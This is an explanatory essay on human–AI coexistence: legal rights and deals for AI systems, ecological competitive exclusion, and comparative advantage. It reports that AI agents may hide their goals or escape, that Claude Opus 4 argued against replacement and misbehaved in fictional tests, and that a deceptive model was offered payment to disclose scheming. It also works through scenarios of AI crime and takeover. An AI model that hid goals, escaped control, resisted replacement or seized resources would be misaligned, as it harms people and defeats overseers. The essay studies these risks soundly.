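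Assadi puts the chance that *r* has recently been above 1 at about 50%. But AI has also benefited from more chips and fresh data, neither of which would grow much during a sudden leap, so he puts the chance of the leap at 5–10%. He last edited the essay in January 2026, before METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That finding makes a sudden leap somewhat more plausible, although Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed at the time.

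Another possibility is that only beings with superhuman skill at coordination will have property rights. Such beings might be able to rob everyone else without coming to fear each other. Assadi doubts that AI systems will coordinate this well, because even perfectly rational parties can hide their strength and may be unable to prove that they will keep a promise. Sharing code might not help, since nobody can read a neural network's intentions from its code. The systems could jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one of them might hide a back door in it. Assadi also points out that the same law protects Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on a beach, though the man is far less sophisticated.

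Finally, AI systems might grant property rights only to one another. Assadi sees no special reason for them to divide the world this way, since companies and alliances might include both humans and AI systems. He thinks this division would be more likely if people denied rights to every AI, because all AI systems would then share a grievance.

Assadi acknowledges that all of this depends on gradual progress. If AI systems spend decades working beside people, borrowing from them and owning shares in the same companies, it becomes hard to rob one group without harming the other. A powerful society of AI systems that appeared suddenly would have no such ties.

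Even perfectly secure property rights would protect people only to the extent that they owned something. In Moravec's forecast, robots respect the market and people die because they cannot afford to live. A landowner might do well in such a world, but a worker with no savings would have nothing for the law to protect. Billions of people would then depend on tax-funded support, charity or a share of AI profits, and Assadi's argument does not show that they would receive any of these.

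### Barnett's case for freedom

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett is more concerned with an earlier period, when some AI agents have their own goals but are too weak to take over the world. He expects them to seek freedom by escaping or by persuading people to grant it. If the law gives them no way to pursue their goals, they have a strong reason to hide them. Their owners then watch them more closely, the AI systems get better at hiding their goals, and distrust grows on both sides.

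Barnett would let AI systems earn money and spend it openly. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. Stealing them would risk deactivation, which would leave it with fewer paperclips. It does better to take a job and buy them. If AI systems turned out to share human goals, they could give their wages away, and people would have lost little. Barnett wants these freedoms in addition to technical controls, and he admits that they would not pacify an AI whose final goal was to steal.

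One reader replied that an AI with wages would still break the law whenever it expected to profit. Suppose it could double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease that kills people but not machines, with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. On average it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth. The authorities would have to catch more than half of such attempts to make the crime unprofitable on average, and many people would die in the attempts that went ahead.

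Barnett answered that people seldom gain from crime because customs and institutions have developed to make it fail. The reader thought this answer overlooked how much people want to fit in, a desire that AI systems might not share. Property gives an AI something to lose, but that deters crime only if the authorities can find the culprit.

### Power, exclusion and enforcement

An AI that can own property can also use it to gain power. If AI systems began with 1% of the world's wealth and increased it by 20% a year while human wealth grew by 5%, they would own more than half within 35 years without breaking any law. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously, but argue that rights would make matters worse only if they allowed an AI about as powerful as humans to become so strong that it neither feared people nor gained from trading with them. Their model predicts war almost immediately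 if AIs have no rights, so at worst rights would delay a war that people would then be less likely to win.

This answer relies on the prisoner's dilemma that the argument started from. If people could safely contain an AI for years by testing and monitoring it, withholding rights would not lead to immediate war, and granting them might create a new danger.

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems duties as well as rights. The law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human supervision. It could also make them keep records of how they used their computing power. A court could fine an AI that broke these rules or ban it from certain kinds of business, penalties that are possible only because, with rights, the AI has money and contracts to lose. The fine would depend on how much the offence had helped the AI escape control, since the offence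 might cause no immediate harm.

AI systems might also agree among themselves to take what humans own. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights might no longer restrain AI systems that could easily coordinate with huge numbers of copies, which is one reason they want to limit copying. Their model treats all AI systems as a single player, so it covers the case where they act together, as long as they need people. Assadi's argument depends on AI systems distrusting one another, but it holds even if people are useless to them. Neither argument gives AI systems a reason to spare people if the systems act together and need nothing from humans.

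Someone also has to enforce the contracts. Human judges run the courts today, and an AI might doubt that they would rule against other humans. People might doubt that a court could collect damages from an AI with copies in twenty countries. Courts can settle small disputes only while both sides would rather keep the courts than destroy them. Hanson and Assadi would expect AI systems to preserve the courts for use against one another. But the AI systems might then want to choose the judges, and people would have to rely on law they did not control.

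### What developers have promised their AI systems

No developer in 2025 or 2026 is known to have given an AI anything like Salib and Goldstein's contract rights, but Anthropic has made some smaller promises. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, though not to act on them. It made these commitments partly for safety, because in tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued against being replaced and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to prevent it. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other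 AI companies.

Anthropic did more than it had promised when it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying customers can still use the model, and the company gave it a newsletter because it had asked for a place to share its reflections. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for later models. In October 2026 it also banned users from sustained and needless cruelty to its models, according to AFP's *Amid Growing Concerns Over AI Consciousness, Anthropic Bans 'Needlessly Cruel' Behaviour* (2026), though the rule does not restrict Anthropic itself. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, had recently called giving rights to AI systems "a recipe for disaster".

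Anthropic's promise to keep a retired model's weights is like a right not to be deleted, which Salib and Goldstein consider too weak to prevent conflict. Keeping the weights may still reduce what an AI loses at retirement, because somebody could run it again later. The promise is fairly believable because storage is cheap, but no AI could sue Anthropic for breaking it.

Promises are harder to rely on when keeping them requires a greater sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, describes how Anthropic in February 2026 dropped a 2023 pledge to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that such one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic made that pledge to the public, but an AI might reasonably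 expect competition to affect promises to AI systems in the same way.

Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution that sets out how it wants Claude to behave. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi notes that the document doesn't specify who must approve changes. He adds that public discussion of the constitution will end up in the training data of later models, so they will know if the company changes it. The risk to its reputation therefore helps hold Anthropic to the document, though less strongly than a court would hold it to a contract.

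Some researchers want to offer deals to misaligned AI systems that are too weak to take over. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a deal in which an AI works safely for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and is paid later if people can verify that it behaved well and would spend the money acceptably. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* treats credibility as a fundamental challenge and points out that an AI needs a better offer if it doubts it will be paid. An AI that puts the chance of payment at one in four needs an offer four times as large as it would if payment were certain.

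Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a test in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, offered Claude 3 Opus a deal. To see whether it would stop deceiving them, they let it object to tasks it disliked, and in some cases offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they donated the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objections to Fish did. This is slight evidence that an AI may respond to an offer, but it also suggests that an AI may not value payment as Salib and Goldstein's model requires.

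Paying an AI $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might also lead it to scheme just to have evidence to sell. Salib told Transformer that confessing could be a bad deal for the AI, since its developers might respond by modifying it or refusing to release it.

AI systems have good reason to suspect that any offer is a trick. Researchers routinely lie to them in tests, developers control most of what they see, and no law protects them from fraud. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes a marker that a company would place around statements it guarantees to be true. The company would train its models to recognise the marker, filter it out of users' messages, and appoint an officer to check every use of it each quarter. It would also keep the weights of its models so that it could later compensate any it had deceived.

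A company could adopt this policy without a change in the law, and a long record of honest use would give AI systems some evidence of the company's honesty. But the policy would restrict false offers of cooperation outside the markers, and researchers use such offers to test whether a model is misaligned.

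## What ecology shows about when competitors coexist

Many plants and microbes live beside their competitors indefinitely without any agreement between them, while others disappear although nothing attacks them. Ecologists have studied the difference for about a century, and people who expect AI to replace humanity often borrow one of their results, the principle of competitive exclusion. This principle rules out lasting coexistence only between competitors that need the same thing in the same way. How far this is true of humans and AI systems matters at least as much as how capable the AI is.

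### Gause's experiments

The best-known evidence for the principle comes from experiments that Gause, a biologist in Moscow, described in *The Struggle for Existence* in 1934. He grew two single-celled organisms, *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, in small tubes of salt water and gave them a fixed amount of bacteria to eat each day. When each species grew alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64.

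When Gause put *Paramecium aurelia* and *P. caudatum* in the same tube, they were eating all the food by the fifth day, when the tube held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. One unit of *P. caudatum* ate as much as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*, so together they ate as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would (65 + 25 × 1.64). After the fifth day, *P. caudatum* dwindled until none remained.

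The animals did not fight. Every day Gause took out a tenth of the liquid, counted the animals in it and destroyed them. Both species lost the same share, but *P. aurelia* won because it bred faster and so took more than its share of the food left by the dead animals.

A small change in conditions could reverse the result. Waste from the bacteria that Gause used as food slowed the growth of *P. caudatum*. In later experiments without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* bred faster than its competitor but tolerated the animals' own waste less well. Either species could then win, depending on whether fast breeding or tolerance of waste mattered more.

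In work published in 1935, Gause also found a pair that coexisted. He explained in *The Principles of Biocoenology* that *P. aurelia* made better use of the bacteria floating near the top of the tube, while a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, made better use of the yeast that settled at the bottom. Each could live anywhere in the tube but had the advantage in its own part. Macmillan's textbook illustration *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* includes a similar result for *P. caudatum*, which died out beside *P. aurelia* but survived beside *P. bursaria*.

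*P. bursaria* eats bacteria and also gets sugars from green algae that live inside it. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* describes an experiment that removed the algae. *P. bursaria* coexisted with competitors that ate the same bacteria when it had its algae, but without the algae, one species drove out the other. The second source of food was enough to change the outcome, even though the two species still competed for bacteria.

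### Hardin's four words

The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the competitive exclusion principle its usual wording, "Complete competitors cannot coexist." In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Hardin (1960) considers two populations that live in the same territory and occupy exactly the same niche, meaning that they make their living in the same way. If one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, the slower one eventually dies out.

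Hardin compares the two populations to savers at an odd bank that pays one of them 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half from each account. The saver with the higher rate ends up with everything, however small the difference. If the two start with equal savings, though, that saver needs about 47,000 years to own 99% of the money.

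Hardin admitted that no experiment could refute the principle by itself. If two similar species coexist, an ecologist who believes in the principle will conclude that their niches differ in some way nobody has noticed. He defended this by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, which physicists also test only as part of a larger theory. But a reply in *Science*, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), called the principle a "trite maxim" that might lead people to neglect important evidence. Savile's *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960) pointed out that closely related Arctic plants with extremely similar needs often grow together, because the harsh climate overrides competition.

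The principle is also a poor guide to which species will win. Hardin describes more than a decade of experiments in which Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the winner varied, and Park could not control the conditions well enough to determine which species won.

Anyone who applies the principle to AI therefore has to show that humans and AI systems are complete competitors. They clearly aren't at present, since only humans need food. But partial competitors can also drive each other out, and ecologists need numbers to predict whether they will.

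### The Lotka–Volterra equations

In the 1920s and 1930s, the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra wrote down equations for two competing populations. With humans and AI as the competitors, they are

d*H*/d*t* = *r*<sub>H</sub>*H*[1 − (*H* + α*A*)/*K*<sub>H</sub>]

d*A*/d*t* = *r*<sub>A</sub>*A*[1 − (*A* + β*H*)/*K*<sub>A</sub>]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *H*, *A* | The number of humans and the amount of AI, each in its own units |
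| d*H*/d*t*, d*A*/d*t* | How fast each number is changing |
| *r*<sub>H</sub>, *r*<sub>A</sub> | How fast each would grow with plenty of everything |
| *K*<sub>H</sub>, *K*<sub>A</sub> | Carrying capacity, the level each would reach without the other |
| α | How much room one unit of AI takes from humans, in human units |
| β | How much room one unit of humans takes from AI, in AI units |

The coefficients α and β summarise competition for many resources at once. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* derives such coefficients from what each species consumes. Each coefficient is a sum with one term for each resource. That term is how much the first species benefits from the resource multiplied by how much the second uses it up, adjusted for how fast the resource renews itself. An AI's consumption of something people never use would add nothing to α, however large it was.

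Suppose that humans alone would level off at 100 and AI alone at 1,000. These numbers are invented, as are the coefficients below. When AI has filled its capacity, it takes up 1,000α of the 100 units of room that humans have. A small human population can then grow only if 1,000α is less than 100, so humans persist only if each unit of AI costs them less than 0.1 of a human unit. If both sides persist, humans settle at

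*H* = (*K*<sub>H</sub> − α*K*<sub>A</sub>)/(1 − αβ)

With α at 0.05 and β at 0.5, this is 50/0.975, or about 51. The table keeps β at 0.5 and varies α.

| Cost to humans of one unit of AI (α) | Humans settle at | AI settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 | 955 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 974 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 995 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 |

Ecologists would call the first three rows coexistence, but humans lose almost half their number in the second row and about nine tenths in the third. If 100 stood for today's population, the third row would mean the loss of more than seven billion people.

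A remnant of a few hundred people could also die out by chance, though this is very unlikely for a population of billions. Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, found that random births and deaths can eliminate one of the competing populations even when their coexistence is stable according to the equations. The risk depends on how much their niches overlap.

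The growth rates *r*<sub>H</sub> and *r*<sub>A</sub> affect how long the human population takes to settle, but they do not appear in the formula for the level it settles at. If human numbers could grow by at most 1% a year and α were 0.2, then once few humans remained, their number would halve about every 70 years. If α were 0.11, just above the limit, each halving would take about 700 years. People would have a long time to notice and respond, provided AI's capacity stayed fixed.

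It probably would not. With α at 0.05, humans die out once AI's capacity passes 2,000, even though each unit of AI is no more harmful than before. If the capacity reached a million, α would have to be below 0.0001 for humans to survive. Human survival depends on the total burden, α*K*<sub>A</sub>, so an AI economy that keeps growing has to keep reducing what each unit takes from people.

### Chesson's condition

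The coefficients combine how much the competitors' needs overlap with how unequal they are as competitors. The ecologist Peter Chesson separated the two in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000). He called mechanisms that reduce the inequality "equalizing" and those that make each species limit its own growth more than its rival's "stabilizing". Gause's two layers of food were a stabilizing mechanism because when *P. aurelia* became common, it mostly ran short of its own food, the floating bacteria.

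For the two equations above, niche overlap is

ρ = √(αβ)

and AI's competitive advantage over humans, which ecologists call the fitness ratio, is

*f*<sub>A</sub>/*f*<sub>H</sub> = (*K*<sub>A</sub>/*K*<sub>H</sub>)√(α/β)

*Environmental context alters plant–soil feedback effects on plant coexistence* applies the same two measures to competing plants. The competitors coexist if

ρ < *f*<sub>A</sub>/*f*<sub>H</sub> < 1/ρ

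When α is 0.05, the overlap is 0.16 and AI's advantage is 3.2. Humans survive, because at that overlap they can withstand an advantage of up to 6.3. When α is 0.2, the overlap is 0.32 and AI's advantage is 6.3, but humans can withstand only 3.2, so they die out. Raising α both increases AI's advantage and lowers the advantage humans can survive.

By Gause's measurements of what his first pair of species ate, α was 1.64 and β was 0.61, so their overlap, ρ, was almost exactly 1. When ρ is 1, both limits are also 1, and two species can coexist only if their competitive abilities are equal. If ρ were 0.001, a species could coexist with a competitor that had almost a thousand times its competitive ability.

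Moravec's claim that species almost never survive superior competitors doesn't account for how much their needs overlap. A superior competitor is deadly to a species that needs the same things, but may be harmless if their needs differ.

### Competitors in the wild

In the 1950s, the ecologist Robert MacArthur studied five species of warbler that looked like complete competitors. They were about the same size and ate insects in the same spruce trees in the north-eastern United States. MacArthur divided the trees into 16 zones and timed how long the birds fed in each. The Cape May warbler kept mostly to the outer branches near the top, the bay-breasted warbler to the shaded middle, and the myrtle warbler spent much of its time near the bottom. This is a convincing account of how rivals can share a tree, though MacArthur did not remove any species to see whether the others would spread into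 its zones.

Plankton are harder to explain. In 1961 G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked how dozens of species of floating algae could live in the same well-mixed lake water, where they all need light and mostly the same nutrients, and where nutrients are so scarce in summer that competition must be severe. His main answer was that the lake changes too quickly. If a species needs several months to drive out its rivals, but the season that favours it lasts only a few weeks, another species will gain the advantage before the first has finished. Conditions for AI also change quickly, but this may not help people in the same way, because the seasons keep shifting the advantage between algae, while computing has been getting cheaper for decades, a trend that favours AI.

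Introduced plants provide a larger test, because people have carried thousands of species to islands where those species had never grown. The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reported in 2008 that New Zealand had about 2,000 native plant species and that roughly as many foreign ones had established themselves in the wild. Only about three of the native species had died out. On oceanic islands generally, the number of plant species has roughly doubled.

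These figures count species rather than individual plants, so a native shrub that once covered a hillside and now grows only on a few cliffs still counts as a survivor. Sax and Gaines also considered a possible "extinction debt", in which long-lived plants persist for centuries after their populations have become too small to last. Even so, the islands are strong evidence against the idea that a wave of new competitors quickly eliminates the species already there.

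Newcomers do not always have the advantage either. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* reports on two forbs (flowering plants that are not grasses) that grow in the same remnants of oak savanna. The native one drives out the introduced one, but only where they meet directly.

### Using up a resource and attacking a rival

Gause covered predation in a separate chapter from competition. He put five *Paramecium caudatum* in a tube and, two days later, added three *Didinium*, a single-celled hunter that needs a fresh *Paramecium* about every three hours. The hunters multiplied, ate every *Paramecium* and then starved. In the competition experiments, by contrast, *P. caudatum* had died out because another species ate its food.

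Predators have caused far more known extinctions than competitors. Tim Doherty and colleagues calculated in 2016 that introduced mammals such as cats, rats and foxes had helped cause the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, or 58% of all recent extinctions in those groups. By contrast, the ecologist Mark Davis found little evidence in 2003 that competition from introduced species had driven long-established ones extinct. Competition is harder to prove than predation, which leaves direct evidence such as carcasses, but the gap is too large to be explained by this alone.

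Some textbook cases of competitive exclusion may have causes other than competition. *Competitive exclusion, coexistence and community structure* re-examines three of them, including the replacement of Britain's red squirrels by grey squirrels from America, and concludes that competition is an unlikely explanation for all three. Grey squirrels carry a virus that rarely harms them but kills red squirrels. Because a population can disappear through hunger, predators or disease, seeing one species replace another is not enough to identify the cause.

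The same doubt applies to Moravec's example, the meeting of North and South American mammals after the Panama land bridge formed about three million years ago. In 2020, Juan Carrillo and colleagues analysed about 20,000 fossil finds to learn why northern mammals came to make up so much of South America's fauna. They traced the imbalance to native southern mammals dying out faster. Animals had spread in both directions at similar rates, and the northern immigrants had not produced new species unusually fast.

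Competition may have caused some of those extinctions, but other causes are possible. Søren Faurby and Jens-Christian Svenning argued in 2016 that the pattern fits a difference in vulnerability to predators, because southern mammals had evolved among fewer dangerous ones. South America's large mammalian hunters, relatives of the marsupials, had already been declining for a long time. In 2022, Sergio Tarquini and colleagues linked their extinction to a cooling climate, the rise of the Andes and changes in the supply of prey. One of these hunters, the sabre-toothed *Thylacosmilus*, died out before the true sabre-toothed cats arrived.

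The marsupials did not disappear either. More than a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas, and one has spread north as far as Canada. The exchange lasted millions of years, whereas Moravec said the northern mammals won in a few thousand. Newcomers did well and many native species died out, but the exchange is poor evidence that superior competitors nearly always eliminate inferior ones.

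The evidence about predators is only partly reassuring for humans. An AI would have no reason to eat people, but it might attack them as a means to something else. Ecological evidence suggests that a rival is usually less dangerous to live alongside than something that kills, but it cannot show which of these an AI would be.

### How well AI fits the comparison

At present, humans and AI systems are limited by different resources. People need food, fresh water and a mild climate, while AI systems need chips, electricity and cooling. This favours humans, because AI systems could run out of chips long before they had taken much of what people need to live. Their needs overlap mainly in electricity, land and water. The overlap is larger than it looks because modern farming depends on power for pumps and fertiliser, so a shortage of electricity can cause a shortage of food. It would grow if solar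 panels began to replace fields.

AI can help people as well as compete with them. In the equations, this help could make α negative or raise the number of humans the world can support. But early help does not guarantee later help. In the first days of Gause's experiment, *P. caudatum* grew better with *P. aurelia* than alone, apparently because the extra animals kept the bacteria closer to their ideal density. When food ran short, this benefit ended and *P. aurelia* drove out *P. caudatum*.

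A new person takes about two decades to raise, but a company can start another copy of a model as soon as it has a free computer. Because each copy needs a computer, fast copying does not by itself raise AI's capacity. It does let AI fill new capacity almost at once and recover quickly from losses, which was how *P. aurelia* won. This difference in speed does not favour humans, especially in a conflict where both sides keep losing members.

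Deliberate design could make coexistence easier or harder. A warbler can't decide to feed in a different part of the tree to spare its neighbours, but engineers can choose which resources an AI uses. They could lower α by placing data centres in deserts, cooling them without fresh water and building new power stations for them. An AI able to redesign itself could raise α. If people guarded one resource, it could switch to another, including one they needed. Developers competing to cut costs might also choose cheap farmland or river water over alternatives that would spare their neighbours.

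Most species live on what they find, whereas humans and AI systems can both open up new resources. New resources help people if they draw AI away from the old ones or if some of the gains reach people, but they do harm if they let AI grow while each new unit still takes a little from people. Suppose AI has 1,000 units on Earth that each place a burden of 0.05 on humans, and then adds 100,000 units in space. If each new unit adds a burden of 0.0001, the total rises from 50 to 60, and humans settle near 40. If each adds 0.001, the total rises to 150 and humans die out. A small demand per unit for minerals or launch sites could have this effect if there were enough units.

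The difference most favourable to humans is that both sides could make agreements. Hardin pointed out that people who fear losing an unrestrained competition try to restrain it. Firms form cartels, workers form unions, and governments pass laws against monopolies. People who share a fishery can also divide it. *Toward a Theory of Coexistence in Shared Social-Ecological Systems* applies reasoning like Chesson's to salmon fishing in Cook Inlet, Alaska, and notes that direct competitors often coexist by using different places or times.

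A rule that reserved enough land, water and power for people would change the equations. If it held AI's total burden to 50, humans would settle at about 50 however large AI became. But the rule would work only while AI systems obeyed it, so it would have to be enforced. Microbes that eat different foods coexist without any rules because their needs overlap little.

The comparison also fails because the equations don't include motives. Unlike a microbe, an AI might spare its rival out of concern, or decide to exterminate it in advance because the rival might grow dangerous.

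### Bardi's treeline

In *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay written with Claude, the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi applies Gause's principle to humans and AI systems. He expects AI systems to run on solar power because it is the most abundant source of energy on Earth. People use most of their land to grow food, so they would compete with AI systems for land. Bardi does not expect AI systems to fight people, but he thinks people could be "paneled out", in the worst case by solar panels covering the entire Earth.

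Bardi thinks the worst case is avoidable, and his model is the treeline. Trees and grasses both need sunlight, and trees usually win by shading the grass. But high on a mountain, it is too cold for trees to grow, and grass survives. Similarly, Bardi estimates that 30–40% of the world's ice-free land is poor for solar panels but decent for people, including cloudy coasts, monsoon valleys and the far north. The best places for panels are deserts, where few people live.

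AI systems would then find better conditions in space. A panel in orbit can receive 1,360 watts per square metre continuously, while Bardi estimates that the best sites on Earth average about 200 after all losses. He expects AI systems to move most of their activity to space and to mine the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, while keeping some mines and panels on Earth.

Bardi identifies the right variable, since AI that lived on sunlight in orbit would overlap with people much less. But his treeline comparison is misleading. Grass survives on the mountain because trees cannot grow there, whereas solar panels still work in cloudy places, though less well, as Bardi admits. His argument holds only if AI systems stop expanding on Earth because space is better, but the indifferent AI that Soares described would use both. It would leave the forests alone only if panels there took more resources than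 they returned, or if it could always use the same materials better elsewhere. In space it would also face launch costs, radiation damage and difficulty shedding waste heat, problems that Bardi considers solvable.

Even Bardi's hopeful future involves large losses. AI systems would take most of the minerals that people had not already mined. He expects a smaller human population with simpler technology, living partly on metal recycled from the ruins of our civilisation and never expanding into space. He hopes that advanced minds will be merciful, but acknowledges that Gause's principle does not determine whether species in separate niches will ignore each other or stay in touch.

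### A model of conditional mutualism

Mutualism is a relationship that benefits both species, such as the one between bees and flowers. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) starts from the idea that people need AI for prediction, memory and physical help, and that AI needs people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. The mutualism is conditional because either side might come to exploit the other unless institutions prevent it.

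Chakraborty turned this into equations for human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. He ran the model from 1,225 starting points, combining 35 levels of AI development with 35 levels of governance. Humans and AI reached a high state of coexistence in 52.5% of the runs, AI dominated in 40.5%, and the two became stuck in a relationship that brought little benefit in 7%. AI that started at a high level of development usually came to dominate.

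A second set of runs compared three levels of governance. Chakraborty scores coexistence on an index that is high when humans, AI and governance all do well and conflict stays low.

| Governance | Coexistence index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.374 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.207 |

Excessive governance prevented domination but held back AI so much that people gained little from it.

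The percentages are shares of a grid that Chakraborty chose, not odds for the real world. A grid with more high starting levels of AI would have produced more domination. He did not fit the model to data, and describes the runs as tests of a stylised model. The model's equations also assume that each side benefits the other and that governance reduces conflict, so the finding that governed mutualism works well follows partly from those assumptions.

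The paper's mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Chakraborty proves that the system always reaches a single stable "coexistence equilibrium" if self-limits, governance and the penalties for conflict are strong enough compared with mutual benefit. But he defines a coexistence equilibrium as any point where the system stops changing, whatever the level of human viability. The 1,225 runs ended in three different kinds of outcome, so they cannot have met the condition for a single equilibrium.

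When Chakraborty raised AI's benefit from the relationship beyond a certain range, domination increased and coexistence declined. The coexistence index depended most on how much each side gained from the other and how much conflict arose from inequality between them. In this model, as in Gause's tubes, a partner that is helpful at one stage can become a danger at another. The model assumes that AI systems would go on needing people for energy, maintenance and data, but whether real ones would is an economic question.

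## Whether humans would still have something to trade

An AI that could do every job better than any person might still gain by paying people to work. Economists call this comparative advantage, and since the early nineteenth century they have used it to explain why a country trades with one that is worse at producing everything. Some writers expect it to keep humans employed however capable AI becomes. Others accept the reasoning but doubt that the pay would buy enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein's plan to keep the peace through contracts works only as long as AI systems gain from human work.

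### Absolute and comparative advantage

A worker has an absolute advantage at a task if they can do it more efficiently than someone else. They have a comparative advantage if they can do it at a lower opportunity cost, which is the value of the other work they give up to do it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is twice as fast, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

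Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep some absolute advantages over AI for a while. Training data may be scarce in some fields, and robots may be clumsier than human hands at delicate work. An AI trained on human writing might prefer people to do certain jobs. They think these advantages will eventually run out but comparative advantage could outlast them, because it depends on what else the better worker could be doing.

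Unlike Alice, an AI isn't short of time, because it can copy itself, but it is short of whatever it needs to run more copies. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could steer a robot around its data centre to repair the servers, but that would tie up chips it could use to search for primes. Suppose a repair would take ten chip-hours. People don't need chips to live, so the AI gains by hiring a person instead and offering in return something that takes fewer than ten chip-hours to produce, such as a vaccine formula.

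Now suppose the AI has plenty of chips but too little energy to run them. The robot and its chips would use 5 kilowatt-hours on the repair. A person would take a day to do it, and needs 30 kilowatt-hours a day for food, heating and everything else. The AI would give at most 5 kilowatt-hours for the work, a sixth of what the person needs. Salib and Goldstein conclude that humans would have no comparative advantage here, and that the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

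Some trade could survive. If a person owned solar panels that produced 30 kilowatt-hours a day and had nothing better to do, both sides would gain if the person did a repair for the AI in exchange for 4 kilowatt-hours. But the AI would save only 1 kilowatt-hour by trading, and could get 30 a day by taking the panels, so the trade would give it little reason not to take them.

According to Salib and Goldstein, lasting trade therefore has two requirements. The AI must stay short of a resource that human workers use little of, which resembles the low niche overlap that lets species coexist. It must also always have a valuable use for more of that resource, as an AI searching for prime numbers would, because there are infinitely many primes. AI systems might also want to buy land or metals that people own, but that trade would end once people had sold them.

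### Smith's case for well-paid jobs

The economist Noah Smith makes the optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He supposes that an hour's appointment with an AI doctor uses one gigaflop of computing power and produces $1,000 of value, while an appointment with a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. Society does best when the AI does the engineering and the human sees patients, which together produce $2,200.

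Smith thinks the work people still do could pay very well, because if AI raised average income to $10 million a year, people would readily spend $300 on a haircut or $2,000 on a visit to the doctor. Salib and Goldstein add that when machines make some goods cheap, spending can shift towards the services that still need people. Farming and manufacturing, for example, shrank as a share of the economy in the twentieth century because they became so efficient.

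Many technologists reply that computing will become too cheap for any of this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society will find more valuable uses for AI, so its opportunity cost will keep rising. That could happen, but comparative advantage does not guarantee it. The opportunity cost of a gigaflop is the value of the best other job it could do, and as chips multiply, the best jobs are already taken. In Smith's example, the AI should replace the human doctor as soon as another gigaflop of engineering is worth less than $800, the difference in value between the two doctors' work. Society can become much richer while the value of one more chip falls. Steve Newman objects more generally, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, that the theory's simplifying assumptions no longer hold in conditions so different from those it was made for.

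Smith never claimed that good jobs were certain. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that they depend on a limit on AI that does not apply to people. If energy were the only limit, he writes, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. He therefore favours laws that restrict how much land and energy data centres use.

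He also gives a reason to think chips will stay scarce without such laws. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making the factories expensive. But they might not stay expensive in the future Smith describes, because an AI that was better than people at everything would also be better at building chip factories.

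### A wage below the price of food

Anton Korinek gave the main reply in an interview for Pethokoukis's *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (2022). He said that comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from an exchange, but does not predict that either can make a living from it.

For example, suppose that in an hour one chip can produce either 1,000 designs or 10 repairs, while a person can produce either one design or one repair. Designs sell for a fifth of a cent each, so the chip earns $2 an hour from designs, and each repair it does instead costs the AI 20 cents in lost sales. The AI will therefore pay a person up to 20 cents for a repair. The person could earn only a fifth of a cent an hour from designs, so they can earn up to a hundred times as much by selling repairs to the AI. But even at 20 cents an hour, they earn $1.60 in an eight-hour day.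 If a day's food costs $3, they will starve even though they gain from the trade.

If a chip-hour is worth *v*, and an AI needs *t* chip-hours to do an hour of human work, a person can earn at most 8*vt* in an eight-hour day.

| Value of a chip-hour (*v*) | Chip-hours to replace an hour of human work (*t*) | Highest daily wage | Cost of a day's food |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.1 | $1.60 | $3 |
| $20 | 0.1 | $16 | $3 |
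| $20 | 0.01 | $1.60 | $3 |
| $20 | 0.1 | $16 | $30 |

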